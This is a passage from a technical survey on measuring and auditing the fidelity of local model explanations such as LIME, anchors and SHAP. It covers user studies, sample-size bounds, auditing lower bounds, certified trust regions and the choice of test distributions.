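Ribeiro and colleagues also ran a study with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The participants predicted the outputs of models that predict income and re-arrest, and a model that answers questions about images. They made predictions before seeing any explanations and again after seeing one LIME explanation or one anchor. For income and re-arrest, they then saw a second explanation of the same kind and made more predictions. They could answer "I don't know", and precision counts only the predictions they made.

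| Task and number of explanations | Precision, LIME | Precision, anchors | Answered, LIME | Answered, anchors | Seconds, LIME | Seconds, anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one | 68.3% | 100.0% | 89.2% | 43.1% | 28.5 | 13.0 |
| Income, two | 89.9% | 87.4% | 78.5% | 62.3% | 37.8 | 10.5 |
| Re-arrest, one | 98.1% | 97.8% | 55.4% | 24.6% | 24.6 | 14.4 |
| Re-arrest, two | 72.9% | 95.8% | 63.1% | 45.4% | 24.4 | 19.2 |
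| First image, one | 57.5% | 93.0% | 71.5% | 31.9% | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Second image, one | 76.3% | 98.9% | 54.2% | 27.3% | 11.1 | 3.7 |

Without explanations, precision ranged from 54.8% on income to 83.1% on re-arrest. Participants with anchors were faster on every task, and their precision was above 90% in five of the six comparisons. With LIME, precision ranged from 57.5% to 98.1%. On the first image, participants answered far more of the questions with LIME than with no explanation, but their precision was slightly lower than the 61.5% without one. A clearly stated rule should prevent this kind of unjustified confidence.

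Participants with anchors also answered far fewer questions. With one explanation on the income task, they were right on 43% of all cases and wrong on none, while those with LIME were right on about 61% and wrong on about 28%. Anchors are better if a wrong prediction would be harmful. But on the re-arrest task, participants with one LIME explanation were as precise as those with one anchor and answered more than twice as many questions, so LIME was more useful there.

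The study was small. The figures for the income and re-arrest tasks are consistent with 13 people making 10 predictions each, so the perfect score on the income task is based on about 56 predictions. Even if these were independent, they would only support a lower bound of about 95%, and answers from the same person about the same rule are not independent. The drop to 87.4% with a second anchor shows that precise rules don't guarantee equally precise predictions by the people using them. Participants answered more questions after the second anchor, and some may have made predictions for people whom neither rule covered.

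Of the 26 participants, 21 preferred anchors to LIME, and 24 expected to be more precise with anchors. The two who expected to be more precise with LIME were in fact more precise with anchors.

### Checking precision without sampling

For some models, we can check an anchor without random sampling. If a model has 12 yes-or-no features and a rule fixes two of them, the rule covers 2¹⁰ = 1,024 inputs. Running the model on all of them gives the exact precision if every covered input is equally likely. With 60 features there are too many inputs to run, but a program called a model counter can count the solutions of a logical formula without listing them.

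Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to anchors in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*. They translated a trained model and an anchor into one logical formula, then used an approximate model counter to estimate how many of the inputs the anchor covers get the output it predicts. Such a counter can estimate the number of disagreements to within a chosen factor even when they are extremely rare, whereas sampling would need about three million inputs without a disagreement to rule out a rate of one in a million. But the method needs full access to the model and a translation into logic, which is impractical for large networks.

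Plain counting also gives every combination of features the same weight. Suppose the model disagrees with a rule on 512 of the 1,024 covered inputs, but those 512 never occur in the data the anchors algorithm samples from. The count then gives a precision of 50%, while the precision under Dₓ is 100%. A low precision from plain counting therefore shows that the rule fails on many possible inputs, but it doesn't prove that the algorithm broke its guarantee. Testing the guarantee requires weighting each input by its probability under Dₓ.

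Another approach is to study the rule that a perfect search would return. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) does this for text by assuming that the algorithm examines every possible rule. It derives which words an anchor will contain for simple models, including linear classifiers. This separates the effects of how anchors are defined from those of limited sampling and greedy search. If the ideal anchor omits a word that matters to the model, taking more samples won't correct the omission.

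Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) addressed the search itself in *Provably Efficient, Succinct, and Precise Explanations*. Their algorithm also explains a single output by finding a few features that nearly determine it, using only query access to the model. It has proven bounds on both the precision of the explanation and the number of features. The anchors algorithm has no such bound on the number of features, as the example with 12 features shows. A user who only wants assurance that a given rule is precise doesn't need these bounds, because testing the rule on a new sample is enough.

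### Faster searches and what happens to the guarantee

Anchors can be slow to compute. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, the original algorithm took an average of 513 seconds to explain one sentiment prediction by Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Their method, MAnchors, reduced this to 59 seconds by reusing parts of earlier searches.

When MAnchors explains an input for the first time, it runs the normal search and stores a short, general intermediate rule with a precision of about 0.8. For a new input, it retrieves a similar stored rule and adapts it. For example, if the rule contains the word "best" and the new sentence contains "nice" instead, MAnchors replaces "best" with "nice". It also removes conditions that contribute little. It then adds conditions as the normal search would, until the rule passes the check P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ.

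The gain is largest for slow models because the time saved comes from making fewer queries. MAnchors used 87% fewer samples on Llama 3. On the other models in the main experiments, the speed-up was 1.69 to 2.11 times. The rules were slightly worse. On Llama 3, average length rose from 4.34 conditions to 5.39 and average coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. On Gemma-2-2B, another language model, average coverage on a sentiment data set fell from 0.17 to 0.13.

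Yu and colleagues don't give a new proof, but the precision guarantee doesn't require one. The final check tests the returned rule on altered versions of the new input, so it doesn't matter whether the search began with an empty rule or a stored one. The guarantee is as good as that check in the underlying implementation. MAnchors does lose the assurance that the early conditions were close to the best for the new input, which is consistent with its longer rules and lower coverage.

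Yu and colleagues set δ to 0.6 in their experiments and describe this as the default for anchors, but Ribeiro and colleagues used 0.05 in the original paper. Read literally, δ = 0.6 means a confidence of only 40%, compared with 95% in the original. Ten altered inputs without a disagreement would then be enough to certify 95% precision, compared with 59 at δ = 0.05. Yu and colleagues report that MAnchors and the original algorithm reached nearly identical precision at this setting. That supports their claim that reusing rules does no harm, but the formal guarantee on each rule is weak for both methods.

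Lowering the required precision also saves time, but it weakens the claim about each rule, whereas a better starting point for the search does not. Yu and colleagues note that Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2024), who combined anchors from many inputs into a description of the whole model, gained speed partly by lowering the required precision and partly by skipping some inputs. Whether the search uses a lower precision requirement or a better starting point, testing the returned rule on new inputs afterward would show how precise it is. For Llama 3, the 59 extra queries would add little to the running time.

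## Methods that give a new explanation for every input

Once a search has returned an anchor, 59 new inputs can be enough to certify it. But a company that runs the search for every customer will have thousands of anchors, and testing one customer's anchor reveals nothing about another's. A method that produces a separate explanation for each input is called an explainer. Anchors and LIME are explainers, and so is SHAP, which divides the credit for a model's output among the features of the input.

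Suppose an explainer produces a different rule for each of 10,000 film reviews. Certifying one rule with 95% confidence as wrong on at most 5% of the reviews it covers takes 59 test inputs. Certifying all 10,000 rules together with the same confidence takes 238 inputs per rule by the union bound, or up to 2.38 million tests. A review can count towards every rule that covers it, but this doesn't help with a rule that covers almost no reviews.

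Most users would accept a weaker claim about the explainer as a whole, such as its average precision or its share of bad explanations. The tester can then check a random sample of explanations, but each one still needs at least one new input to which it applies.

### Consistency and sufficiency

Dasgupta and colleagues measure an explainer in two ways. Suppose it highlights one word in each review. Its consistency is the probability that two reviews with the same highlighted word get the same output from the model. For sufficiency, the second review only has to contain the word highlighted in the first, whatever the explainer highlights in it. Writing e(x) for the explanation of x:

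consistency = Pr[ f(x′) = f(x), given e(x′) = e(x) ]

sufficiency = Pr[ f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) applies to x′ ]

Here x comes from D, and x′ comes from D restricted to the inputs that meet the condition. For anchors, sufficiency is the average precision. For a decision tree the two measures are equal, because every input reaches exactly one leaf. In general, either can be higher.

High consistency can be uninformative. SHAP has perfect consistency for every model, because the SHAP values of an input always add up to the model's output minus a constant, so two inputs with identical values must have the same output. LIME does not have perfect consistency for every model. For example, a model with two features outputs 1 exactly when both have the same sign. It gives different outputs for the inputs (2.5, 0.5) and (−2.5, 0.5), but LIME gives both the same explanation, with an importance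 of 0.44 for the second feature and none for the first.

Consistency also limits how well a reader can predict the model from the explanation alone. If the consistency is c, a reader who knows the most common output for each explanation will predict f correctly with probability between c and (1 + c)/2. For example, a consistency of 0.8 corresponds to a fidelity between 80% and 90%.

### Estimating them from one sample

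To estimate consistency, the tester draws n inputs and runs both the model and the explainer on each. Each input's score is the share of the other inputs with the same explanation that also have the same output. An input whose explanation appears nowhere else in the sample scores 0. The estimate is the average score. Sufficiency is estimated the same way, except that each input is compared with all other inputs to which its explanation applies.

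For the ten film reviews from the first section, the number of the rule that applies can serve as the explanation. Rule 1 covers three reviews with a negative output and one with a positive output. Each negative review matches two of the three others and scores 2/3, while the positive one matches none and scores 0, so the four scores add up to 2. The scores add up to 1 for rule 2 and 1 for rule 3, so the estimated consistency is 4/10.

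Giving unmatched explanations a score of 0 makes the estimate too low on average. Dasgupta and colleagues bound the mean-squared error by

4/n + ( Σ p(π) · exp(−(n − 1) · q(π)) )²

The sum runs over all explanations π, where p(π) is the probability that an input receives π and q(π) is the probability that π applies to an input. The first term bounds the variance. The second is the squared bias, which comes from explanations that apply to only one input in the sample.

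They derive a simpler condition from this. If the explainer has k distinct explanations, a mean-squared error of at most ε is guaranteed when

n ≥ k · (12/ε) · ln(3/ε)

For 100 distinct explanations and a mean-squared error of 0.01 (a typical error of 0.1), this requires about 684,000 inputs, mostly because of the simplification. The quantity p · exp(−(n − 1)p) is never larger than 0.37/(n − 1), so the bias for 100 explanations is at most 37/(n − 1). Substituting this into the original bound shows that 620 inputs are enough for consistency. The required number still grows in proportion to k when k is large.

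The proof of the variance term has a gap for sufficiency. It assumes that replacing one input changes the estimate by at most 4/n. This is true for consistency, where an input affects only others with the same explanation, but for sufficiency one input can lie in the regions of many explanations. Suppose f has the same output everywhere, and each explanation covers its own input plus a shared region containing 0.1% of D. The true sufficiency is 1. In a sample of 1,000, there is a 37% chance that no input falls in the shared region, which makes the estimate 0. Otherwise the estimate is almost exactly 1. The mean-squared error is therefore about 0.37, while the theorem gives 0.14. Such heavily overlapping regions are unusual, but an auditor can't rule them out for an unknown explainer.

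### Experiments on text and decision trees

Dasgupta and colleagues tested the estimator on a linear sentiment classifier for film reviews. They compared four explainers that highlight words, using five samples of 1,000 reviews.

| Explainer | Consistency | Sufficiency | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word with the largest weight in the model | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Anchors | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
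| First word | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| All words | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The figures make sense if uniqueness is the number of distinct explanations divided by the number of reviews. The paper describes it as the share of reviews with a unique explanation, but a unique explanation scores 0 for consistency, so consistency could not be 0.69 if half the explanations were unique.

The bias is largest in the last row, where the explainer highlights the whole review. The whole review determines the model's output, so the true consistency and sufficiency are both 1, but the estimates are 0 because no two reviews were identical. The consistency estimate in the third row must also be too low, since the true consistency of any explainer for a two-class model is at least 0.5. The estimator ranks the first three explainers sensibly, but a low score can mean either that the explanations are wrong or that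 they rarely repeat.

A second experiment used decision trees as both the model and its explanation, so the correct value was again 1. The estimate was accurate after very few samples when the trees had 64 leaves, but it took 4,300 samples to reach 0.9 when they had 2,048. The simplified condition would require about 14 million inputs for an error of this size, whereas the original bound requires fewer than 8,000.

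Requiring explanations to be more precise can make them harder to audit, because it leaves fewer records to test them on. For one person in a data set on income, Dasgupta and colleagues computed two anchors, with required precisions of 0.5 and 0.95. The first applied to 7,438 test records, 95% of which had the same output, and was the explanation for 2,364 of them. The second applied to 1,690, 98% of which had the same output, and was the explanation for only 53.

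### Explanations that never repeat

SHAP and LIME output lists of decimal numbers, which almost never repeat exactly. Although SHAP's true consistency is 1, the estimates were at most 0.03 on all six data sets tested. Rounding the values to one decimal place raised the estimate to 0.95 on the income data, but it stayed at 0 on a chess data set. Keeping only the sign of each value gave 0.33 on chess and 0.68 on income.

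These scores apply to the rounded explanations, so a user who reads the unrounded values can't rely on the scores directly. An auditor who tries five ways of rounding and reports the best score needs a new sample or a correction for the five attempts.

No estimator can solve the problem in general. Dasgupta and colleagues prove this with two explainers for a model that outputs "positive" on half of an infinite set of inputs and "negative" on the other half. The first explainer gives every input a unique explanation, so its consistency and sufficiency are both 1. The second pairs each positive input with a negative one and gives both the same explanation, so each measure is 0.5. In a finite random sample, the probability of drawing both members of any pair is 0. The auditor therefore sees only unique explanations in both cases and can't tell which explainer produced them.

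### Auditing an explainer from sampled decisions

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies explanations that each cover a region of inputs, so checking one doesn't require an exact repeat of an input. The paper considers a company that has reason to mislead, for example by making its hiring decisions look fairer than they are. Rejected applicants could pool their data, decisions and explanations, and check whether each applicant's explanation fits the others' cases.

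In their framework, the explanation of an input x consists of a region Rₓ containing x and a simple classifier gₓ that should match f there. For an anchor, Rₓ is the set of inputs the rule covers, and gₓ always predicts the same output. For LIME and gradient-based methods, they take Rₓ to be a small area around x and gₓ to be a linear classifier. SHAP doesn't fit the framework because its values don't specify a region or a definite local classifier.

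The local loss of an explanation is its disagreement rate inside its region:

L(x) = Pr[ gₓ(x′) ≠ f(x′), given x′ in Rₓ ]

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg note that this corresponds directly to the local version of sufficiency. For the explainer as a whole, they don't average the local losses, because an average can't distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones. They instead choose a threshold γ and define the explainability loss as the share of inputs whose explanations have a local loss of at least γ:

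L_γ = Pr[ L(x) ≥ γ ], with x drawn from D

How hard it is to estimate this share depends on the explainer's locality, λ, which is the smallest probability under D of any of its regions. If λ is one in a million, an auditor may need about a million draws from D to find another input in the smallest region.

The auditor receives n random inputs, with the model's output and the explanation for each. The audit succeeds if its estimate lies between L_γ₍₁₊ε₁₎ − ε₂ and L_γ₍₁₋ε₁₎ + ε₂. Here ε₁ allows some imprecision about whether an explanation's loss is above the threshold, and ε₂ allows some error in the estimated share.

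### Why small regions make auditing expensive

The upper bound comes from a simple procedure. The auditor splits the sample into two parts and uses the second to test the explanations of the inputs in the first. For each explanation, the auditor finds the inputs from the second part that fall inside its region and, if there are enough of them, computes the disagreement rate. The estimate is the share of the tested explanations whose rate exceeds γ. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of inputs needed is at most

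Õ( 1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²) )

The first term is the number of draws needed to estimate a share of explanations, and the second is the number needed to collect enough inputs in every region. Suppose γ = 0.1 and ε₁ = 0.1, so the auditor must distinguish a local loss of 9% from one of 11%. Estimating one such loss to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes about 18,400 inputs by Hoeffding's inequality. If the smallest region contains 1% of D, collecting that many there takes about 1.8 million draws. With ε₂ = δ = 0.05, the constants in the proof raise the total to about 120 million.

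Since λ is a minimum, a single tiny region can make this bound useless even if all the other regions are large. An auditor who wants only an upper limit on L_γ could count every explanation with too few test inputs as a failure, which would be sensible if such explanations were rare.

The lower bound shows that some explainers really do require a number of inputs roughly proportional to 1/λ. For any auditor, any input distribution that meets a mild condition and any small enough λ, there are a model and an explainer of locality λ for which the estimate is wrong with probability at least 1/3 whenever

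n ≤ c₀ / ( max(ε₁, ε₂) · λ^(1 − c₁·max(ε₁, ε₂)) )

where c₀ and c₁ are constants. The explainer in the proof outputs rules of the same form as anchors. With the proof's constants, both tolerances at 0.01 and a λ of one in a billion, the auditor needs more than 7 million inputs.

An auditor who sees few inputs in each region can't always determine L_γ, even by combining weak evidence from many regions, because some explainers with different values of L_γ produce the same evidence. Suppose the auditor has one test input per region. Explainer A is wrong on 10% of every region, while explainer B is never wrong in half of the regions and wrong on 20% of each of the others. At γ = 0.15, L_γ is 0 for A and 0.5 for B. Each test input has a 10% chance of revealing a disagreement in both cases, so the auditor can't tell the explainers apart.

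With two test inputs per region, both inputs would show a disagreement 1% of the time for A and 2% of the time for B. To hide this difference as well, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct two lists of error rates with the same average, average square, average cube and so on up to a high power. The model assigns each region an error rate at random from one of the lists. When both tolerances are 0.01, an auditor with fewer than 24 inputs in every region learns nothing about which list the model used. If n is below the bound, probably no region contains 24 or more inputs.

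The theorem establishes that such an explainer exists, but other explainers with small regions may be easier to audit. The result matters most when the company can't be trusted, since it could deliberately choose an explainer that is hard to audit.

### An example with three spheres

A better explainer cannot always avoid small regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe a model for which accurate explanations of a common type must have tiny ones. The inputs lie on three spheres with the same centre and slightly different radii. Each sphere is equally likely, and the inputs are spread evenly over it. The model outputs +1 on the inner and outer spheres and −1 on the middle one.

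Some explainers use a linear classifier inside a ball, as gradient methods implicitly do. For any point on the outer sphere, their explanation either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers a region with probability at most 3^(1−d), where d is the number of dimensions. At d = 20, this bound is less than one in a billion.

This is because a linear classifier has a flat boundary, while the spheres are curved. A ball with more probability than this must cover wide caps on the spheres. At least half of its probability then lies on matching caps of two neighbouring spheres, where the correct outputs are opposite. Almost every point on one cap has a partner directly above or below it on the other, so close that the flat boundary rarely passes between them. The classifier therefore usually gives both points the same output, which is wrong for one of them. Its error rate is at least 1/3 on the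 two caps, and so at least 1/6 on the whole ball.

The example is artificial, because at d = 20 the radii of the middle and outer spheres differ by less than one part in a million. The model also has a short, perfect explanation: the output is −1 on the middle sphere and +1 elsewhere. The theorem therefore concerns linear explanations inside balls, and doesn't show that complicated models lack explanations that cover large regions.

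Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect the same problem with real images, though they base this on published examples and don't measure it. A map of the important pixels in one photograph is so specific that the linear classifier it implies would work on almost no other natural image. They consider anchors auditable on tabular data with few features. In the tabular experiments by Ribeiro and colleagues, even the lowest average coverage was 1.1%.

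### An auditor who can choose the inputs

These limits apply to an auditor who sees only randomly sampled inputs with their outputs and explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg say that more access to the model could remove the obstacle, but leave the kind of access to future work. One useful kind would let the auditor obtain an explanation, draw new inputs from D inside its region, and run the model on them. The number of model queries then no longer depends on the size of the region.

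With this access, the auditor can estimate the average local loss from independent trials. In each trial, the auditor draws an input x, obtains its explanation, draws one new input from Rₓ and checks whether gₓ predicts the model's output there. The probability of a disagreement equals the average local loss, so the usual 738 trials are enough for ε = δ = 0.05, even if no explanation repeats.

The average loss also limits L_γ. By Markov's inequality, the share of explanations with a local loss of at least 10% is at most ten times the average loss. If there is no disagreement in 598 trials, the average loss is at most 0.5% with 95% confidence, so at most 5% of the explanations have a local loss of at least 10%.

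Computing 598 explanations may take a long time, since LIME queries the model 5,000 times for each one by default. A faster design uses 59 explanations and tests each on 29 new inputs from its region. If the explanations match the model in all 1,711 tests, at most 5.3% of explanations have a local loss of 10% or more, again with 95% confidence. The limit is slightly above 5% because an explanation that bad could still pass its 29 tests, though it would do so less than 5% of the time. Both designs require a very good explainer. Even if every explanation has a local loss of only 0.1%, the chance of passing all 1,711 tests is just 18%. Allowing a few disagreements would again help, but would require more tests.

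The auditor must obtain each explanation before choosing the test inputs, or the company could tailor the explanation to them. Drawing from D inside the region may also be difficult. An auditor can search a collection of reviews for a word, but no collection of photographs is likely to contain a second image in the tiny region around the first. Artificial images would come from a distribution other than D.

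### Searching for a region where every point fits

A user who has a local explanation without a region can use model queries to find one. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, look for the largest cube around an input in which the explanation is accurate at every point. For a model with a numerical output, they score each point by

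h(x) = 1 − |f(x) − g(x)|

and require h(x) ≥ θ throughout the cube. They call h(x) the fidelity at x, but it is a score for one point, unlike fidelity as a probability over D.

The Ecertify algorithm tests one cube at a time. If it finds no violation, it tries a larger cube, either doubling the width or going halfway to the smallest cube that has failed. If it finds a violation, it goes halfway back to the last cube that passed. Each test uses at most Q queries and skips the part of the cube that has already passed. After a set number of tests, the algorithm returns the largest cube that passed.

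There are three ways to look for violations:

- The uniform strategy draws points evenly from the cube.
- The uniform incremental strategy picks random centres and samples around each, using more centres and fewer points per centre in each round.
- The adaptive strategy also starts from random centres, but repeatedly drops the half with the better scores and samples more around the rest.

If h* is the lowest score in the tested region and ĥ is the lowest score the uniform strategy finds there, then

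Pr[ ĥ ≤ h* + ε ] ≥ 1 − exp(−Q · F(h* + ε))

where F(v) is the share of the region with a score of at most v. If 1% of the region has a score within ε of the worst, 300 queries will find such a point with probability at least 95%. But F is unknown, and without further assumptions it could be arbitrarily small at h* + ε. Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate F from the sampled scores and replace the unknown h* with either ĥ or θ. The resulting confidence can be badly wrong, since a narrow area of low scores that the search missed leaves no trace in the sample.

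### Why the lowest score is harder to bound than the average

A small area that the sample misses can change the average of a bounded score only slightly, but however small the area is, it can lower the minimum by as much as the score's full range. So no fixed number of random queries can guarantee a bound on the minimum for every model.

In one of the test problems used by Dhurandhar and colleagues, the model's output near the origin is the sum of its d input features, and the explanation predicts 0.75 times that sum. With θ = 0.75, the explanation is accurate enough wherever the sum lies between −1 and 1. The sum is largest in the corner of the cube where every feature is at its maximum, so the correct half-width is 1/d.

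Suppose d = 1,000 and a cube has a half-width of 0.005, five times the correct value. In the worst corner, the sum is 5 and the score is −0.25. At a random point, however, positive and negative features mostly cancel out, so the average score is about 0.98. By Hoeffding's inequality, fewer than one random point in 200 million violates the requirement, so a uniform search with 10,000 queries would almost certainly accept this cube.

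Dhurandhar and colleagues nevertheless report that the uniform strategy found the exact half-width of 0.001 with 10,000 queries per region. Uniform sampling over the whole cube can't explain this, because it would almost never find the violations that should stop the search at that width. The starting width or some other detail of the search may have helped, so the result is weak evidence that random sampling can find the true limit in high dimensions.

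They also give a formula, based on extreme value theory, that estimates how far the true minimum lies below the smallest observed scores. It doesn't need F, but it holds only as the number of queries goes to infinity, and the confidence it gives falls as the dimension grows. If the two lowest scores differ by ε/10, the formula gives 91% confidence that the true minimum is within ε in 2 dimensions, 39% in 20 dimensions and less than 1% in 100.

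Knowing how quickly the model's output can change gives a much stronger guarantee. Suppose the output changes by at most l per unit of distance, and the explanation is a linear formula that has a weight vector of length a and is exact at x. The explanation and the model can then differ by at most (a + l) · r at distance r from x. If the permitted error is 0.25 and a = l = 1, the explanation is certain to be within that error at every point within 0.125 of x, without any queries. For a large neural network, though, a proven value of l may be so large that this region is tiny.

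On real data, the regions may be useful even without a strict guarantee. Dhurandhar and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP on two image data sets and two tabular ones. LIME's regions were typically much wider than SHAP's, but SHAP was usually more accurate at the input itself. For one loan applicant, LIME's explanation did not meet the threshold even at the applicant's own data, so it had no region.

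They also reused LIME explanations for other applicants in the same credit data set, which saved more than 80% of the model queries. An applicant counted as covered if the 60% of features that LIME ranked highest fell within the region. This condition is looser than lying inside the cube, so the evidence that the reused explanations were accurate comes from the scores measured afterwards. In a separate check, explanations computed inside a region shared on average 85% of their top five features with the certified explanation, compared with 77% outside. This modest difference suggests that the model's behavior doesn't change sharply at the edge of a region.

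### Searching for a region where most points fit

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, permit a small share of errors inside the region. Their region is a box around the input, with a lower and an upper limit for each feature. A point is faithful if |f(x) − g(x)| is below a chosen tolerance. The purity of the box is the probability that a point drawn uniformly from it is faithful, which is the explanation's fidelity under that distribution. A user might require a purity of 99% with 99% confidence.

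Finding the largest pure box is much harder than testing whether a given box is pure. Havasi and colleagues prove that in the worst case, even finding a box within a fixed factor of the largest volume requires a number of model evaluations that grows like the number of ways to choose half of the D features. There are 252 ways for D = 10, about 185,000 for D = 20 and about 155 million for D = 30. The proof constructs that many possible patterns of faithful points, each with a different largest box, such that one evaluation can rule out at most one pattern.

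Their algorithm settles for a large box that may not be the largest. It first finds an interval for each feature separately, with all other features fixed at their values in the input. It then combines features step by step, using the limits it has already found to narrow the search. At each step, it:

1. samples points within the current limits and labels each one faithful or unfaithful,
2. searches for a box that contains many faithful points and no unfaithful ones,
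3. draws new points from that box and accepts it only if all of them are faithful.

If any new point is unfaithful, the algorithm adds it to the labelled points and searches again. The third step applies the clean-sample rule and permits a smaller error probability with each attempt, so that the total stays below δ. For 99% purity at 99% confidence, the first attempt needs about 510 new points and the hundredth needs about 1,340, compared with over 7,000 under pacX's schedule.

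As with anchors, a poor search can make the box too small, but a final test on new points is still valid. Havasi and colleagues report that their boxes were significantly larger than those of the baseline methods and covered the data better. The boxes can also reveal that an explanation is misleading. If the box is narrow along a feature listed as unimportant, the model depends on that feature more than the explanation indicates.

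A region can be much larger if a small share of its points may violate the requirement. In the example with 1,000 features, a cube in which every point satisfies the requirement has a half-width of 0.001, while one in which 99% of points satisfy it can have a half-width of about 0.021. The larger cube is adequate for a user who will encounter typical points from it, but not for someone worried about an adversary who can choose the input. Neither calculation uses D, so most of the real inputs inside a box with 99% purity could still violate the requirement.

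*Regional Explanations* (2025) also uses regions to reduce the number of separate explanations. Its method, R-LOCO, divides the input space into regions where the same features matter to a similar degree. R-LOCO is meant to correct a flaw in LIME and local SHAP-type values, which can give importance to features that neither affect the output nor depend statistically on features that do. Larger shared regions would also let an audit use fewer test inputs, because more of them would fall in each region. But R-LOCO's importance scores don't predict an output, so someone would have to attach a prediction rule to each region before measuring fidelity.

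## Choosing the distribution the inputs are drawn from

An explanation can have high fidelity under one distribution and low fidelity under another, as with Havasi and colleagues' boxes. A guarantee covers only the distribution the tester sampled from. Which distribution to use depends on which of the model's outputs someone wants to predict, so statistics can't determine it.

### Five sources of test inputs

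| Source | How the tester draws inputs | What the measured fidelity describes |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbations of one input | Alter parts of the input at random | The model's response to changes in that input |
| Resampled table rows | Fix the features named in a rule and copy the others from a random row | The model's response when those features stay the same and the rest vary |
| Held-out natural data | Pick at random from a collection set aside in advance | Inputs like those in the collection |
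| Generated data | Sample from a generative model | Inputs which that generator produces |
| Logged deployment inputs | Pick at random from the model's logs for a stated period | Inputs that users sent in that period |

Held-out natural data is the usual choice. Its features are related as they are in the world, and anyone with the collection can repeat the test. But the collection may differ from the population it came from. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues trained boosted trees on balanced versions of their tabular data sets, in which every class is equally common. About 76% of the people in the Adult data set earn at most $50,000, so a balanced test set would contain about twice the natural share of high earners. Natural data also contains few rare cases.

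Most users of an explanation care about the inputs the model will receive, and logs come closest to those. However, logs don't exist before launch, and privacy rules may require deleting some of them. Several entries often come from the same user, so the results are correlated. A random sample of September's logs supports a claim about September, and extending that claim to October requires assuming that the inputs haven't changed much.

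A generator can supply any number of inputs, including kinds that are rare in natural data or too private to share. Researchers who test explanations of language models often want counterfactual inputs, which are altered versions of the original that might change the answer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) notes that writing these by hand is costly, so later work uses models to generate them. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, the counterfactual keeps the original passage and replaces only the question. But generated data has gaps too. If a language model rarely writes sarcastic film reviews, a test on its reviews gives little evidence about sarcastic ones.

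### The case for altering one input

Perturbing an input requires little data beyond the input itself. The tester can also generate only inputs that meet the explanation's conditions. Ribeiro and colleagues' anchor for the man near the decision boundary had nine conditions, and a collection of 10,000 records may not contain anyone else who meets all nine, but a program can produce thousands of altered records that do.

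Perturbations can also separate the effects of features that almost always occur together in natural data. In a table of real people, almost everyone listed as a husband is also male and married. The rules "if husband, then high income" and "if male and married, then high income" make nearly the same predictions on real rows, so held-out data can't show which features the model responds to. A tester can find out by changing one feature and keeping the others fixed.

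Ribeiro and colleagues found surprising behaviour this way in a model that answers questions about pictures. The model answered "dog" when asked "What animal is featured in this picture?", and the anchor for this answer was the single word "What". It also answered "dog" to altered questions such as "What floor is featured in this picture?" Few people would ask that, so a test on natural questions would probably have missed this behaviour.

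The same example shows the main weakness of perturbations, which is that a model may behave differently on artificial inputs than on natural ones. When Ribeiro and colleagues asked the model "What color is the wall?" about the same picture, it answered "white". The anchor applies to this question but predicts a different answer. One failure doesn't contradict a precision of 95%, but the altered questions all came from a sentence about an animal in a picture, so the 95% may not hold for the questions people ask.

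### How anchors alter text and table rows

Ribeiro and colleagues replace the words outside an anchor with similar ones, which gives fairly coherent sentences. But every altered version of "This movie is not bad" has five words, so a test of the anchor "not" and "bad" never includes "The acting is not bad but the plot is terrible", although the anchor applies to it.

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers*, point out that the official implementation of Anchors by default masks words with a fixed placeholder for an unknown word, rather than replacing them with similar words. In their simplified description, each word outside the anchor has an independent 1/2 chance of being masked.

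For the five-word sentence, masking can produce only 2³ = 8 versions that keep "not" and "bad". A tester could run the model on all eight and compute the precision exactly. But none of them contains a new word, so masking shows only whether the output stays the same when other words are removed, not whether a word such as "terrible" would reverse it.

Longer texts have a different problem, because the test almost never includes lightly edited versions of them. If 100 words lie outside the anchor, the chance that masking removes fewer than 20 of them is less than one in a billion. Lopardo and colleagues warn that masked sentences can be meaningless and can mislead a classifier. They still use masking because it is the default and because it is equivalent to deleting the word for the word-count classifiers they study. The package can also replace words with predictions from the language model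 BERT, and they report that their results for linear classifiers still hold with this option.

For tabular data, copying the rest of the row from the validation data preserves the relationships among the copied features but breaks their relationship to the fixed ones. About a third of the people in the Adult data set are women, so if a rule fixes only "relationship = husband", about a third of the sampled rows will describe a female husband. The tester can avoid this by sampling only real rows that satisfy the whole rule, but few rows satisfy a rule with low coverage. Impossible rows may do little harm on average, since the anchors' average precision on real test rows was still close to or above the 95% target.

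### Images and GANchors

For images, the anchors algorithm divides the picture into patches, keeps those in the anchor and superimposes another picture over the rest. Ribeiro and colleagues call the resulting distribution "quite unrealistic". They found it informative anyway, because an image classifier still predicted beagle with over 90% confidence when parts of the dog appeared underwater, in the sky or with a human body. They warn that these explanations can't be compared across images.

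David, Keane and Noh (2019), in *GANchors*, replaced the superimposed pictures with output from a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN includes a generator that turns a list of random numbers into an image resembling its training data. To sample an image for a given anchor, their method:

1. starts from random numbers and generates an image,
2. measures how much the image differs from the original within the anchor's patches,
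3. adjusts the numbers until this difference is below a threshold,
4. pastes the original patches into the generated image.

The test used a classifier of handwritten digits and one image of each digit, with three runs and 15 patches per image. The last row of the table shows the results with an additional network that generates good starting values.

| Source of altered images | Minutes per explanation | Precision | Patches in anchor |
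|---|---|---|---|
| Other pictures superimposed | 0.08 | 0.982 | 4.2 |
| GAN | 4.46 | 0.987 | 1.87 |
| GAN with suggested starting numbers | 1.62 | 0.993 | 1.63 |

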